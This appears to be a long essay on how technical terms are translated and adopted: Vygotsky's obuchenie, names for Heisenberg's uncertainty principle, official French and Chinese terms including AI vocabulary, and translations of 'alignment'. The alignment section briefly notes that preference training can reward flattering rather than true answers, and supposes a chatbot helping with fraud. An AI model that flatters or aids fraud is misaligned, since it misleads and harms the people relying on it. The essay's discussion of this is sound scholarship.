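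Vygotsky gives the example of two children whom an ordinary test would rate as equal, because each can solve the problems of an average seven-year-old. With hints and demonstrations from an adult, one can solve problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other manages only those for seven and a half. The gap between what each can do alone and with help is two years for the first child and six months for the second. Vygotsky called this gap the zone of proximal development and argued that teachers should aim at it.

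In *Mind in Society*, Vygotsky concludes that "the only 'good learning' is that which is in advance of development". In Stanley Mitchell's new translation of the essay, *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (2017), the line is "the only good method of teaching is that which runs ahead of development". Mitchell's version is advice to teachers, but the older one sounds like an odd remark about pupils, and a reader could easily miss that it concerns what schools should do.

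American psychologists usually defined learning as a lasting change in behaviour caused by experience. A reader with that definition in mind could think Vygotsky's zone of proximal development covers anything a person can do with help. Vygotsky disagreed, pointing out that an adult who learns to type gains a skill but hardly changes mentally, whereas learning to write transforms how a child thinks. Cole describes another misunderstanding, that Vygotsky thought children could learn only in formal lessons. The essay says plainly that they learn to speak from their parents.

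Russian readers seem less likely to overlook the teacher. Cole reports that when Vygotsky and his colleague Alexander Luria described the work of two German psychologists, the Russian text had "teaching" where the German word normally means "learning". He attributes this partly to a difference between national traditions. Andrew Sutton, whom Cole quotes, observed in 1980 that Soviet psychologists studied teaching difficulties as much as Western ones studied learning difficulties. So American readers might have looked for a theory of the learner even if the translation had been perfect.

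No replacement for "learning" as a translation of *obuchenie* has worked well enough to test its effect. Sutton warned that "learning" made much Russian research "wholly meaningless" in English. Cole and his colleagues began writing "teaching/learning", but the phrase was awkward and few others adopted it. Cole could not get the publisher to add a note to the book. In *The perils of translation*, a message to an email discussion list, Cole (2020) says that "instruction" puts too much emphasis on the teacher's control. Myra Barrs, who edited Mitchell's translation, prefers "teaching" to "learning" but warns that it still loses the two-sided meaning. She quotes the Vygotsky scholar Nikolai Veresov, who calls *obuchenie* "a cooperative activity of a teacher and a student". Mitchell still wrote "learning" in many places, including the essay's first sentence.

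The 1978 editors also changed much more than one word. They cut passages, including some on a Soviet movement for the scientific study of children, so Mitchell's translation is nearly 2,000 words longer. Gillen, in *Versions of Vygotsky*, blames deficient editions in general for misreadings of the zone. The definition in *Mind in Society*, which Dowling quotes, includes problems that a child solves "in collaboration with more capable peers". The corresponding definition in Mitchell's version mentions only adults. The editors had inserted material from another of Vygotsky's essays, so the mention of peers may be Vygotsky's own. Either way, a reader who thinks that the zone is mainly about classmates helping each other did not get that idea from the translation of *obuchenie*.

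The case that "learning" misled readers is still stronger than the case that "instinct" did. The mistake is the one the English word would suggest, and there is some evidence that Russians did not make it. The criticism also comes from someone who had a part in the translation. But the case lacks a comparison group of English-speaking readers who had the same text with a better word.

### What is uncertain about an electron?

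The uncertainty principle sets a limit on how sharply an electron's position and momentum (its mass times its velocity) can both be defined. In its modern form it is

Δ*x* Δ*p* ≥ *ħ*/2,

where Δ*x* and Δ*p* are the spreads, or standard deviations, of position and momentum, and *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Suppose a physicist prepares 2,000 electrons in exactly the same way, then measures the position of 1,000 of them and the momentum of the others. Both sets of results will be spread out, and however good the instruments are, the product of the two spreads will not fall below *ħ*/2, apart from sampling error. Since the physicist measures each electron only once, the spread in momentum can't be the result of a position measurement having disturbed it.

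*Insights into teaching quantum mechanics in secondary and lower undergraduate education* (2017) describes research by Ayene and colleagues, who found that many students attributed quantum uncertainty to outside influences, faulty instruments or the disturbance caused by measuring. Only a few saw it as a property of the electron itself. The uncertainty principle has several names, and one of them may be responsible for the misunderstanding.

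| Name | Literal meaning | Where it appears | What a reader might suppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ungenauigkeit* | inaccuracy | Heisenberg's 1927 paper | The measurement is imperfect |
| *Unbestimmtheit* | indeterminacy | Heisenberg's 1927 paper and later German usage | No exact value exists |
| *Unschärfe* | blurriness | Arnold Sommerfeld's 1939 textbook; now common in German | The electron is smeared out |
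| Uncertainty | – | Usual English name since about 1930 | The value exists but nobody knows it |
| *Cebuzhun* (测不准) | cannot be measured accurately | First Chinese name | Measuring causes the problem |
| *Buqueding* (不确定) | uncertain, not definite | Newer Chinese names | The value is unknown or not fixed |

Heisenberg used the word *Ungenauigkeit* in the abstract of *Über den anschaulichen Inhalt der quantentheoretischen Kinematik und Mechanik* (1927), and Conal Boyce found it on nine pages of the main text. In *Physics and linguistics notes on the formation of the vocabulary*, Boyce complains that one English translation has "uncertainty" for this word in the abstract, while another has "indeterminacy" there and "uncertainty" later. He suspects that "uncertainty principle" caught on because it sounded serious but was vague enough to attract philosophers. This is a guess, and Boyce admits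 that he doesn't know German, though anyone can check his list of pages.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle* (2001) reports that Heisenberg preferred to speak of "inaccuracy relations" or "indeterminacy relations". The astronomer Arthur Eddington called them the "Principle of Indeterminacy" in 1928, but "uncertainty principle" soon became the usual English name. "Indeterminacy" better conveys the view that an electron has no exact position and momentum at the same time, because a person can be uncertain about something definite, such as the number of coins in a closed jar.

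German pupils make this mistake too. Müller and Schecker, in a German textbook chapter on pupils' ideas about quantum physics, quote one who said that the electron really has a particular place but we don't know it. Others thought it was hard to locate because it moved so fast. "Blurriness" does not suggest either idea. The comparison with English isn't perfect, because German teachers don't all use the same word. Passon and Grebe-Ellis (2015), in *Was besagt die Heisenberg'sche Unschärferelation*, ask whether Δ*x* stands for an inaccuracy, a blur, an indeterminacy or an error, and find the German wording ambiguous. Still, the comparison suggests that the main difficulty is giving up the belief that everything has a definite position.

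A term's everyday meaning can mislead people even without translation. *Student reasoning about sources of experimental measurement uncertainty* (2020) notes that physicists use "error" to mean uncertainty in a measurement, while many students think it means someone made a mistake. Müller and Schecker likewise found that some German pupils associated "probability" with vagueness.

### Did the Chinese name make measurement the culprit?

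The first Chinese name, *cebuzhun yuanli*, literally "the principle that one cannot measure accurately", seems the most likely to mislead. The physicist He Zuoxiu blamed it for the mistake the test would predict. In an article reposted on a Chinese measurement forum in 2007, he wrote that some people had taken the name literally and concluded that measuring disturbs the particle and so causes the uncertainty. He objected that hydrogen atoms had obeyed the principle long before anyone built a scientific instrument. He added that the German and Russian names do not suggest inaccurate measurement. That is wrong about *Ungenauigkeit* but fair for the other German terms.

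The idea that measurement is to blame goes back to Heisenberg, though. He imagined locating an electron with a microscope that uses light of wavelength *λ*. The position is then uncertain by roughly *λ*, because a microscope cannot show details much smaller than the wavelength of its light. But light comes in particles, each with momentum *h*/*λ*, where *h* is Planck's constant, so the electron receives a kick of about that size. Multiplying the two gives

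*λ* × *h*/*λ* = *h*.

Halving the wavelength makes the position twice as precise and the kick twice as large. *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026) likewise describes Heisenberg's original insight as the idea that measuring one quantity inevitably disturbs the other. His colleague Niels Bohr objected before Heisenberg's paper was printed that the kick alone is not enough to explain the uncertainty, because a physicist who knew its size could allow for it. The uncertainty remains because the same experiment cannot determine how large the kick was.

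Werner and Farrelly (2019), in *Uncertainty from Heisenberg to Today*, find several meanings of "uncertainty" in Heisenberg's 1927 paper, and show that he did not separate two ideas that physicists now prove as different theorems. One limits how narrowly position and momentum can both be spread in any set of identically prepared particles. The other limits how accurately an experimenter can measure both together, and includes the trade-off between accuracy and disturbance. "Cannot be measured accurately" is a reasonable description of the measurement theorem, but it is misleading when applied to the theorem about spreads, which is the one in most textbooks.

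Chinese physicists have since adopted other names. *The translation and evolution of "Uncertainty Relation" in China* (Hou, Sun and Zhao, 2020) traces the change from *cebuzhun yuanli* to *buquedingdu guanxi*, "uncertainty relation". A 2024 article by Cao Zexian in a Chinese physics journal uses *buquedingxing yuanli*, "uncertainty principle". The new names do not mention measuring, so comparing Chinese students taught before and after the change could show whether the old name had misled them much.

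The available examples are not encouraging. Fu (傅), an electronics professor in Taiwan, calls *cebuzhun* a popular translation, says that the principle has no direct connection with the accuracy of measurements, and recommends the newer name. But in the same paragraph he explains that uncertainty arises because measuring a particle inevitably disturbs it. On the forum where He's article appeared, one user defended the old name, arguing that measuring position does prevent you from measuring momentum. The user asked who would draw a conclusion from three characters alone, and thought "uncertain" would tell a beginner nothing about the subject.

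The newer name may also cause confusion, because Chinese engineers use *buquedingdu* for the ordinary uncertainty of a measurement, such as that of a weight on a scale. The forum member reposted He's article because he was campaigning against the modern theory of measurement uncertainty and thought quantum physics supported him. He was arguing about whether a quantity has a true value that instruments can approach without limit, not about how to translate Heisenberg, but he evidently saw a connection between the two.

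He Zuoxiu was probably right that *cebuzhun* encouraged some readers to attribute quantum uncertainty to the act of measurement. But physicists and students who never saw the Chinese name, beginning with Heisenberg, also attributed it to measurement, and at least one writer who rejected the name kept that explanation.

### When an inaccurate translation is useful

A translation can also be more useful because it departs from the original. "Cathexis" is uglier than *Besetzung*, but it has only one meaning, and analysts easily formed other terms from it, such as "hypercathexis" for an extra charge of mental energy. "Occupation" would have been more faithful, but English speakers also use it for jobs.

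The word "principle" also departed from the German. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it appears nowhere in the German version of Heisenberg's 1930 book, only in the English. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the relation should not be called a principle, since physicists can derive it from quantum theory but cannot derive quantum theory from it. Yet within months of his 1927 paper, Heisenberg was calling it "a general law of nature" and hoped to derive the rest of the theory from it. "Principle" may have expressed this ambition better than his own term did. Little came of the ambition, and a later proposal to rebuild quantum theory from basic principles does not include the uncertainty relation among them.

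Vygotsky's zone of proximal development is the most likely case of a misreading that produced something valuable. In *ZBR and ZPD* (the concept's Russian and English initials), Veresov complains that most interpretations of Vygotsky simplify his theory or break it into fragments. The English concept has become broad enough to include help from parents and classmates with almost any task. This may poorly represent what Vygotsky meant by *obuchenie*, but it gives researchers a reason to study how children learn outside lessons, which Cole also wants them to do.

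## Do official terms take hold, and can a bad term be replaced?

Critics of a translated term often fail to replace it, even when their criticism is sound. Few people followed Cole in writing "teaching/learning" for *obuchenie*, and Solms left "ego" and "id" in his revision of Freud. Fryer kept Chinese terms he disliked because other translators already used them. This is lock-in, in which a term persists because others use it, even if a better one is available. France, Quebec and China have official bodies that try to get people to use better terms, and several researchers have counted words to see whether this works.

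### A model of two rival terms

A small model, invented here purely as an illustration, shows how a better term can lose. Suppose the writers in a field choose between terms A and B for the same concept, and let *p* be the share who already use A. A writer who chooses A gains

*a* + *kp*,

and a writer who chooses B gains

*b* + *k*(1 − *p*).

The numbers *a* and *b* stand for the quality of each term, such as how clear or short it is. The number *k* stands for how much a writer benefits from using the same word as everyone else. A is worth adopting when the first sum is larger than the second, which works out as

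*p* > 1/2 − (*a* − *b*)/(2*k*).

If A is better by 0.2 and *k* is 1, the threshold is 1/2 − 0.1, or 40%. When only 30% of writers use A, choosing A gives a writer *b* + 0.5, while choosing B gives *b* + 0.7. Writers therefore drift back to B, which makes A even less attractive. At 50%, A gives the higher payoff and takes over. If everyone used B and then switched to A together, each writer would gain 0.2, but a writer who switched alone would lose 0.8.

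A better term is easier to establish early, when the 40% of the field needed to establish it may be only a handful of people. If ten people write about a concept, four can establish the better term, but in a field of 10,000 it takes 4,000. Japan's government dictionaries had this advantage for the many concepts that had no settled Japanese name. A proposal to split the Chinese word for safety into two terms would lack it, because everyone already uses the existing word.

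Textbooks raise *p* for a whole class at once, and students care most about the words their teachers and classmates use. A standards body can lower the threshold. If an official requirement makes A worth another 0.3 to each writer, the threshold falls from 40% to 25%. An announcement may also convince writers that everyone else is about to switch, and if enough of them believe it, they will switch too.

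Writers can make switching easier by putting the old term in brackets after the new one. Readers then understand the text whichever word they know, so agreement matters less. If this halves *k*, the threshold falls to 30%. However, the brackets also keep the old term in circulation.

Many technical terms also compete with their English equivalents. If a French programmer does half of their reading in English, they would see the French term only about half the time, even if every French writer used it. For the term to reach the 40% threshold, 80% of French writers would have to use it.

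### How researchers measure uptake

Term uptake is the share of times people actually use a given term, rather than a rival, to name a concept. Asking people which term they use is not very reliable, because they may name the one they think is correct. *Methodology for the design of a standard research protocol* (Quirion, 2003) proposed counting terms in a representative sample of documents written by institutions, and tested the method on transport vocabulary. Quebec's language office expresses uptake as a percentage called the "coefficient of implantation".

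An official term can spread quickly and still be much rarer than the word it was meant to replace. France's terminology commission, the Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française, recommended *mot-dièse* for "hashtag" in 2013. According to its report on 2023, the number of French web pages containing both words rose from 2 in 2012 to 13,000 in 2024, a 6,500-fold increase. In a large press database, however, *mot-dièse* appeared 15,000 times and *hashtag* 378,000 times. The table combines the commission's counts with Google Books counts from the linguist Berthele's *Googling Toubon* (2015).

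| Concept | Official French term | Rival | Where counted | Share for the official term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | *logiciel* | *software* | Google Books, about 2008 | 99% |
| Crowdfunding | *financement participatif* | *crowdfunding* | *Le Monde* articles, 2023 | 81% |
| Hashtag | *mot-dièse* | *hashtag* | Academic journals | 10% |
| Hashtag | *mot-dièse* | *hashtag* | Press database | 4% |
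| Scanner | *numériseur* | *scanner* | Google Books, about 2008 | 0.6% |

The shares are approximate, partly because one article can contain both terms. Counts of written documents also miss speech, which can differ a great deal. *Facteurs sociaux de la variation terminologique dans les enquêtes d'implantation terminologique* (Quirion, 2013) reviews nine surveys done in Quebec between 1979 and 1992, while the government was promoting French at work. At a Montreal brewery, middle managers used standard French terms with their superiors and trade slang with their subordinates. A study of car vocabulary found that translators and journalists adopted the language office's terms, while trainee mechanics kept the popular ones, partly as a sign of belonging.

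Quirion concludes that the social group people belong to governs most of the other influences on which term they choose. In one survey, however, the occupation and education of hi-fi customers made no significant difference to their knowledge of terms or attitudes to them. The same survey found that hi-fi sellers, technicians and enthusiasts had settled on their own vocabulary before the official terms reached them. The model treats a field as a single group, but in practice each group within it can have its own *p*, so two terms can coexist for decades.

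### Which terms do people adopt?

In a 2017 doctoral thesis, Kim tested how several properties of French computing terms related to their uptake. According to Zubková and Lazar (2025), in *Linguistic Preservation in the Digital Age*, Kim found that the shortest terms did best in France, though length mattered less in Quebec. Terms with a single meaning in computing also did better than vaguer ones. Having several French names for the same concept hindered uptake, and some concepts had as many as five in Quebec.

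In France, people adopted the less transparent terms more widely, contrary to what ISO's advice would suggest. One possible reason is that transparent terms tend to be long. *Zone d'accès sans fil* ("wireless access area") is clearer than "hotspot", but few people would want to say it several times a day.

Kim also considered timing, on the theory that a French term has a better chance if it is available when people first need a name for the concept. The theory fits the model but is hard to test, because researchers can seldom date either a term's creation or when people started talking about the concept.

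The French names for spam show that a short word can still fail. The commission chose *arrosage*, which normally means watering a garden. Quebec's *pourriel* combines *courriel* ("email") and *poubelle* ("dustbin"). When Zubková and Lazar asked French computing students for a French word for spam, about a quarter gave *pourriel* and none gave *arrosage*.

### Does official approval make a difference?

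In France, groups of experts propose terms, the Académie française has the final say, and the government publishes the approved terms in its official gazette, the *Journal officiel*. Government publications must use them, but everyone else is free to ignore them. By the end of 2024, the list contained 9,570 terms.

Zsombok (2020), in *Prescribing French*, followed 54 of these terms from computing, telecommunications and entertainment in French newspapers from 2000 to 2017. For each one, Zsombok estimated how likely journalists were to choose it over the English word in the three years before official approval and the three years after. Approval was effective only when people were already using the term. In a dissertation from the same year, Zsombok found the same pattern in tweets from 2010 to 2016, though for only four terms. Among the newspapers, conservative ones used more of the official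 terms than those specialising in technology did.

The model would predict this if approval can push a term over its threshold but cannot help a term that nobody uses. However, the commission may also have been approving terms that were already spreading and would have kept spreading without its help. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what happened to similar terms that the commission did not approve. The Délégation générale à la langue française et aux langues de France, the government office that coordinates work on new terms, has since asked linguists in Toulouse to trace ten concepts whose French names the commission approved in 2014. According to the commission's report on 2024, the linguists are comparing each official term year by year with the English word and with French rivals, including any that the commission rejected. If a rejected rival did just as well,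 that would suggest that approval made little difference.

Berthele looked for an effect of official approval in books published between 1950 and 2008. He started with 801 pairs of French and English terms from official lists for sport and telecommunications. In 350 of the pairs, neither term appeared in Google Books, and only 181 pairs had enough data. In these, authors moved towards the English terms over time, and official approval made no detectable difference (p-value 0.60). The estimated effect was slightly positive, but its margin of error was nearly four times as large, so Berthele could have missed a real benefit.

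The drift towards English is also partly an artefact of the method. *Arrosage* already appeared in books about watering gardens long before spam existed. When "spamming" began to appear in books in the 1990s, the French word's share fell, even though people still used it in the same ways. Berthele acknowledges this problem and adds that some of the terms may have needed more time. He suspects that the official lists matter mainly as a symbol that French does not need to import words.

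### What computing students prefer

Zubková and Lazar's survey covered 68 students from a computing school near Paris, half in November 2023 and half in April 2024. Each student read 20 sentences containing an English computing term, replaced it with the official French one if they knew it, and said which they preferred. In both groups, most students preferred the French term for only three concepts: *télécharger* for "download", *pare-feu* for "firewall" and *mobile* for "smartphone".

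Students who knew a French term often still preferred the English one. In the two groups, 73% and 85% could supply *courriel*, but 100% and 88% preferred "e-mail". Most students also knew that *télécharger* is the official word for both "upload" and "download", yet they preferred the English "upload", perhaps because it distinguishes sending a file from receiving one. Quebec avoids this ambiguity by using a separate verb for "upload", *téléverser*.

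Some 78% of the students thought it important to protect French from English words, but 74% preferred English terms in computing (the article also gives this figure as 90%). Of the 50 students who explained their preference, 30 said that English was the default language of programming, and 22 said that English terms were easier to understand internationally. Only 12 complained that the French terms were less precise. Their reasons were mostly about what other people use (*kp* in the model), and less about the quality of the words.

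The survey is small and comes from one school, so other French speakers may well differ. It also records which terms students said they preferred, not which ones they use in writing.

### When a replacement succeeds

*Logiciel* is the clearest success in Berthele's data. Until the mid-1970s, French books used "software" about as often as *logiciel*, or more often. By 2008 they used *logiciel* roughly 125 times as often as "software". *Logiciel* is short, has no competing everyday meaning, and easily forms further terms, such as *logiciel espion*, "spyware". But official approval may not have caused its success, since Berthele saw no strong change after approval in any of the terms he examined closely. The success is also less complete outside books. In Zubková and Lazar's first group, 88% of students still preferred "software", as did 56% in the second.

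*Financement participatif*, "participatory financing", has largely replaced "crowdfunding" in the general press. *Le Monde* used the French term in 39 articles in 2023 and the English one in only 9. French crowdfunding regulations also use the French term, so lawyers and companies have a reason to use it whether or not they like it. The Banque de France and the financial markets regulator still mention "crowdfunding" alongside it, though.

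*Mégadonnées*, for "big data", has had a more mixed result. The commission chose it in 2014 over *données massives*, which was already in use. By 2023 web pages in France contained over 466 times as many uses of *mégadonnées* as in 2013, so a term with very few users can spread after approval. But *données massives* was still more common, and institutional websites mostly used "big data". The commission may have split the people willing to use a French term between the two.

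Chinese has replaced borrowed words too. The journalist Liu (2026) writes that *delüfeng*, which imitates the sound of "telephone", coexisted with *dianhua*, "electric speech", in the 1920s. Liu thinks *dianhua* won because it was easier to understand and suited Chinese word formation. That may be true, but by the same reasoning *luoji*, the borrowed word for logic, should have lost too, and it survived. Replacements can also come late, as when Chinese physicists renamed Heisenberg's principle.

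Official bodies sometimes have to replace their own terms. In February 2026, the French commission withdrew *module d'extension* and *additif*, which it had approved in 1999 and 2003 for software add-ons such as plug-ins. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Bulletin officiel n° 12 du 19 mars 2026* gives *module complémentaire* as the new term but notes that people also use *extension*.

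### French names for AI

Most of the French commission's decisions on generative AI terms date from September 2024, nearly two years after the release of ChatGPT. Its 2025 booklet, *50 termes clés de l'intelligence artificielle*, collects them along with some older ones.

| English term | Official French term | Term the commission advises against |
|---|---|---|
| Token | *jeton textuel*, "text token" (2024) | – |
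| Prompt | *instruction* or *instruction générative* (2024) | *invite* |
| Foundation model | *modèle génératif*, "generative model" (2024) | *modèle de fondation* |
| Chatbot | *dialogueur* (2018) | *agent conversationnel* |

A "prompt" can be a request to an AI system or the sign on a screen that invites a user to type a command. The commission had already recommended *invite* for the sign, so using *instruction* for the request keeps the two apart. However, the 2025 edition of the *Petit Robert* dictionary lists *prompt* in the AI sense without mentioning *instruction*.

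The decision on "foundation model" is harder to defend. AI researchers use the term for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Such a model need not generate anything. The commission's own definition of *modèle préentraîné*, "pretrained model", is much closer to that meaning. A French reader who follows the official list could conclude that every foundation model is generative, so standardising the term could spread that mistake.

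"Agent" causes a different problem because it is used for several kinds of software. The booklet still has the definition from 2000, which describes software sent over a network to carry out a task for a user without the user's intervention. The commission advises against calling a chatbot an *agent conversationnel*, while Quebec's language office recommends the term. In July 2026 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026), wrote that generative AI tools had begun as simple *agents conversationnels* and gradually become *agents d'IA*. It was contrasting chatbots with systems that plan and act, but it called both of them agents.

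*Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article from the French data protection regulator's research lab, lists confusion with "conversational agent" among the reasons agentic AI is hard to define. *Dialogueur* would have made the contrast clearer, but the commission is not entirely consistent either, since it accepts *agent de dialogue* as a synonym. Students were no more enthusiastic about *dialogueur* than the competition authority was. Only about a fifth of those in Zubková and Lazar's survey could supply the term, and all of them preferred "chatbot".

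### China's word for "token"

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies charge for using the models by the token. Chinese already had *lingpai* for the tokens that computer systems use to check a user's identity and *daibi* for blockchain tokens, and people had used both words for AI tokens too. Zhang Zhonghong and Zhang Qingrui (2025), in *The Philosophy of Laozi and Daoyuan*, preferred *daoyuan*, which alludes to the Dao of Chinese philosophy.

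On 25 March 2026, China's national committee for scientific terms released *ciyuan* for trial use as the translation of "token" (cited in Li Zhendong and Wu Xintong, 2026). *Ci* means "word" and *yuan* means "unit" or "origin". Liu calls *ci* plain and accurate, but a token can also be a punctuation mark or part of a word, and Zhang and Zhang point out that AI systems split images and sound into tokens too. The French *jeton textuel* ("text token") also leaves out images and sound. Neither term is likely to mislead an engineer, but a beginner could take *ciyuan* to mean a whole word.

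The Chinese government has strongly supported *ciyuan*. The head of the National Data Administration used it in a speech two days before the committee's announcement. China Daily's *Opinions sought for data terms standards* (2026) reports that in April a standards committee asked for comments on 22 draft national standards that set the Chinese and English names of data terms, including "token".

State media soon took up the word. In May, the People's Daily (2026) used *ciyuan* throughout an article on AI, with "Token" in brackets at the first mention. It reported that China's daily use of tokens had risen from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. Academics have adopted *ciyuan* too. *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略* (Ouyang and Huang, 2026) has both *ciyuan* (词元) and "Token" in its title.

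People in the industry have been slower to change. In a report on the news site Huanqiu, the narration uses *ciyuan*, but a manager at the cloud company Volcano Engine says "Token", and the editors add *ciyuan* in brackets. This is consistent with the model, since many newspaper readers first heard of tokens in 2026 and met the official name early, whereas engineers had been saying "Token" for years. These are only examples, though, and measuring uptake properly would require counting both words in a representative sample.

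The English word also still affects what people think *ciyuan* means. Another Huanqiu article, a warning about token scams, describes *ciyuan* as a temporary identity card for logging in to websites, a digital asset such as an electronic ticket or a game skin, and a resource that AI services consume. Only the last is the concept the committee named. The first two are other meanings of the English "token", and the committee chose a separate Chinese word partly to keep these meanings apart.

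## How has the word "alignment" been translated, and what meaning came with it?

The English word "alignment" has changed its meaning since AI researchers took it up around 2015. At first it named the problem of getting very capable AI systems to act as people intend. It has since become an everyday engineering term for training chatbots to give answers that people like. A translator can carry over either meaning, and the translated word often doesn't show which.

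### From rockets to chatbots

Sociologists were using "alignment" for human behaviour long before AI researchers did. Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* cites 1976 work by Randall Stokes and John Hewitt on "aligning actions", such as apologies and excuses, which bring people's conduct back into line with what their culture expects. The AI sense is very similar, though there is no sign that AI researchers took it from sociology.

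According to the timeline in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in November 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, adopted the term in 2015, and the researcher Paul Christiano used it in 2016. It became much more common in 2018, when a newsletter and an online forum included it in their names.

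Arbital's *AI alignment*, an early online reference page, defines the problem as developing advanced AI so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". The term was meant to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers must point a rocket. The page rejects "control problem" because it sounds as if the rocket is already heading the wrong way and someone has to wrestle with it. It also describes "AI safety" as too weak, since engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for keeping bridges from falling down.

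Even the first people to use the word "alignment" disagreed about its meaning. Russell meant building AI systems with good goals that defer to people. Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute meant getting good results from AI by any technical means, including limits on what a system can do. Christiano meant building systems that try to do what their users intend. A chatbot that tries to help its user commit fraud is aligned in Christiano's sense but hardly in the other two.

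The engineering sense came with GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a post by a researcher on catastrophic AI risks, recalls that GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French if the user gave it the start of a list of fruits and their French names, but it didn't follow instructions. Researchers trained it to follow them and called this training alignment. The post objects that getting a model to do what people want differs from getting it to want to, because a model can also fail through lack of ability.

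One common training method starts by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Developers then fit a score, *r*, to each answer so that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. The method is very effective commercially. *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research, quotes OpenAI's report that its raters preferred a small model trained this way to a version of GPT-3 over 100 times larger. But the formula does not distinguish an answer that people prefer because it is true from one they prefer because it flatters them.

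Newcomers now often meet this meaning first. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents instruction training and human feedback as the fundamental approaches to alignment, but adds that the concept is much wider. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) observes that much research aims at generic helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that even these preferences are mainly businesses' task preferences, and finds that chatbots' scores on preference tests closely track their general ability.

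*What just happened?* describes how "alignment" gradually lost meaning as researchers at AI companies came to count work on better products as alignment research. A comment in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* says the term was unclear because the original community defined it badly, not because outsiders corrupted it. The early disagreements support the comment, although applying the term to product work did add new confusion. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* reports informal Twitter polls in which people split about evenly over whether alignment includes choosing good goals or only getting an AI to pursue the goals it is given. Readers of a translation may therefore disagree about what alignment means for the same reasons English readers do.

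### What translators chose

The choice of word is easy in some languages. French *alignement* and Spanish *alineación* are close relatives of the English word, and German and Dutch writers often use "alignment" itself. Korean has *jeongnyeol*, "lining up", which programmers also use for sorting a list. Other languages have several possible translations, or use a borrowed word.

| Language | Term | Literal meaning | Where it appears |
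|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | *duiqi* | lining up evenly | Academic and company writing |
| Japanese | *araimento* | none (borrowed by sound) | Legal scholarship, Wikipedia title |
| Polish | *wyrównanie* | levelling, evening out | Technology website |
| Polish | *dostosowanie* | adapting, adjusting | Law journal |
| Polish | *wychowywanie* | upbringing | Government document |
| Polish | *zgodność* | conformity, consistency | Wikipedia |
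| Russian | *vyravnivanie* | levelling, evening out | Philosophy journal |
| Russian | *soglasovanie* | coordination, bringing into agreement | Philosophy journal, Wikipedia |
| Indonesian | *penyelarasan* | harmonising | Wikipedia text |

In 2025 the Indonesian Wikipedia article on AI alignment used *penyelarasan* in its text, but its title meant "AI control problem". The Russian and Arabic articles had similar titles. "Control problem" was the more usual English name before "alignment" became popular, so these titles may date from that time. They also keep the adversarial tone that Arbital wanted to avoid. There was no article in Malay, a close relative of Indonesian.

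Japanese writers borrow the sound of the English word, as *araimento*. The lawyer Okamoto, in *法律学としての AI アライメント*, argues that alignment can't belong to science and engineering alone, because it involves values, and that Japanese legal scholars should take it up as a branch of law. Although the borrowing is opaque, Okamoto forms a new term with it, listing *hōteki araimento*, "legal alignment", among the keywords. Wikipedia's *AIアライメント* uses the borrowing in its title but calls an aligned system *seigō shita*, "consistent", a word made of Chinese characters that Japanese readers already know.

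The *BSL AI Glossary*, part of a British Sign Language collection of curriculum terms, defines alignment as keeping an AI system's behaviour consistent with human goals, values and safety requirements, and adds that no system can be entirely free of risk. A student who learns the sign from the glossary learns this broad meaning with it.

### Adapting or upbringing?

"Alignment" is hard to translate into Polish. Members of the Polish branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and takes AI risk seriously, debated the translation at length on Slack. According to a second-hand account, they settled on *dostosowywanie*, which means making something suitable for a purpose.

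*Wyrównanie* is the most literal candidate, and at least one AI translator has used it. Poles use the word for levelling ground and settling accounts, and in the phrase *wyrównanie szans*, "equal opportunities". Without an explanation, a reader could take "levelling AI" to mean making AI fair to different groups or bringing it up to human ability. Dataconomy's *Wyrównanie AI* (2025) defines the term as making AI systems beneficial, predictable and adapted to human values. However, the article reads like a machine translation, so it shows that the word is in use but not that Polish specialists prefer it.

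*Dostosowanie* makes clear that one thing has to adapt to another. The legal scholar Kasprowicz uses it for the alignment problem in *Problem dostosowania jako wyzwanie kulturowe i prawne*, with the English in brackets. The Slack group's *dostosowywanie* comes from the same verb but stresses an unfinished process. English "alignment" can mean either the process or the result, whereas Polish speakers usually have to choose one. *Dostosowywanie* seems to describe current systems better, since developers keep correcting them and they still misbehave.

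*Zgodność* names only the result. Poles also use it for compliance with the law, so it suggests checking a system against known rules, although a large part of the problem is that nobody can write all the rules down. *Wychowywanie* instead suggests a long effort to shape a character that will one day act on its own. This suits the attempt to give AI good values, but developers can't assume an AI has the ordinary human instincts that parents can count on in a child.

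Each candidate emphasises a different part of the problem, and *dostosowywanie* seems a sensible compromise. But the group's agreement doesn't bind anyone else. In 2025, lawyers, civil servants, Wikipedia editors and website owners were still using four different words, which makes it hard for a newcomer to find what others have written.

### Levelling against coordination in Russian

Russian translators have a similar choice between *vyravnivanie*, "levelling", and *soglasovanie*, "coordination". Makedonsky (2026), in *Некоторые вопросы перевода научных исследований по экономике искусственного интеллекта*, says popular science articles use both but calls *vyravnivanie* "semantically deficient". Makedonsky sees alignment as what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a company's owner, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about what is going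 on and may pursue other aims. "Levelling" doesn't convey this, so Makedonsky proposes "goal coordination" or "coordination of incentives".

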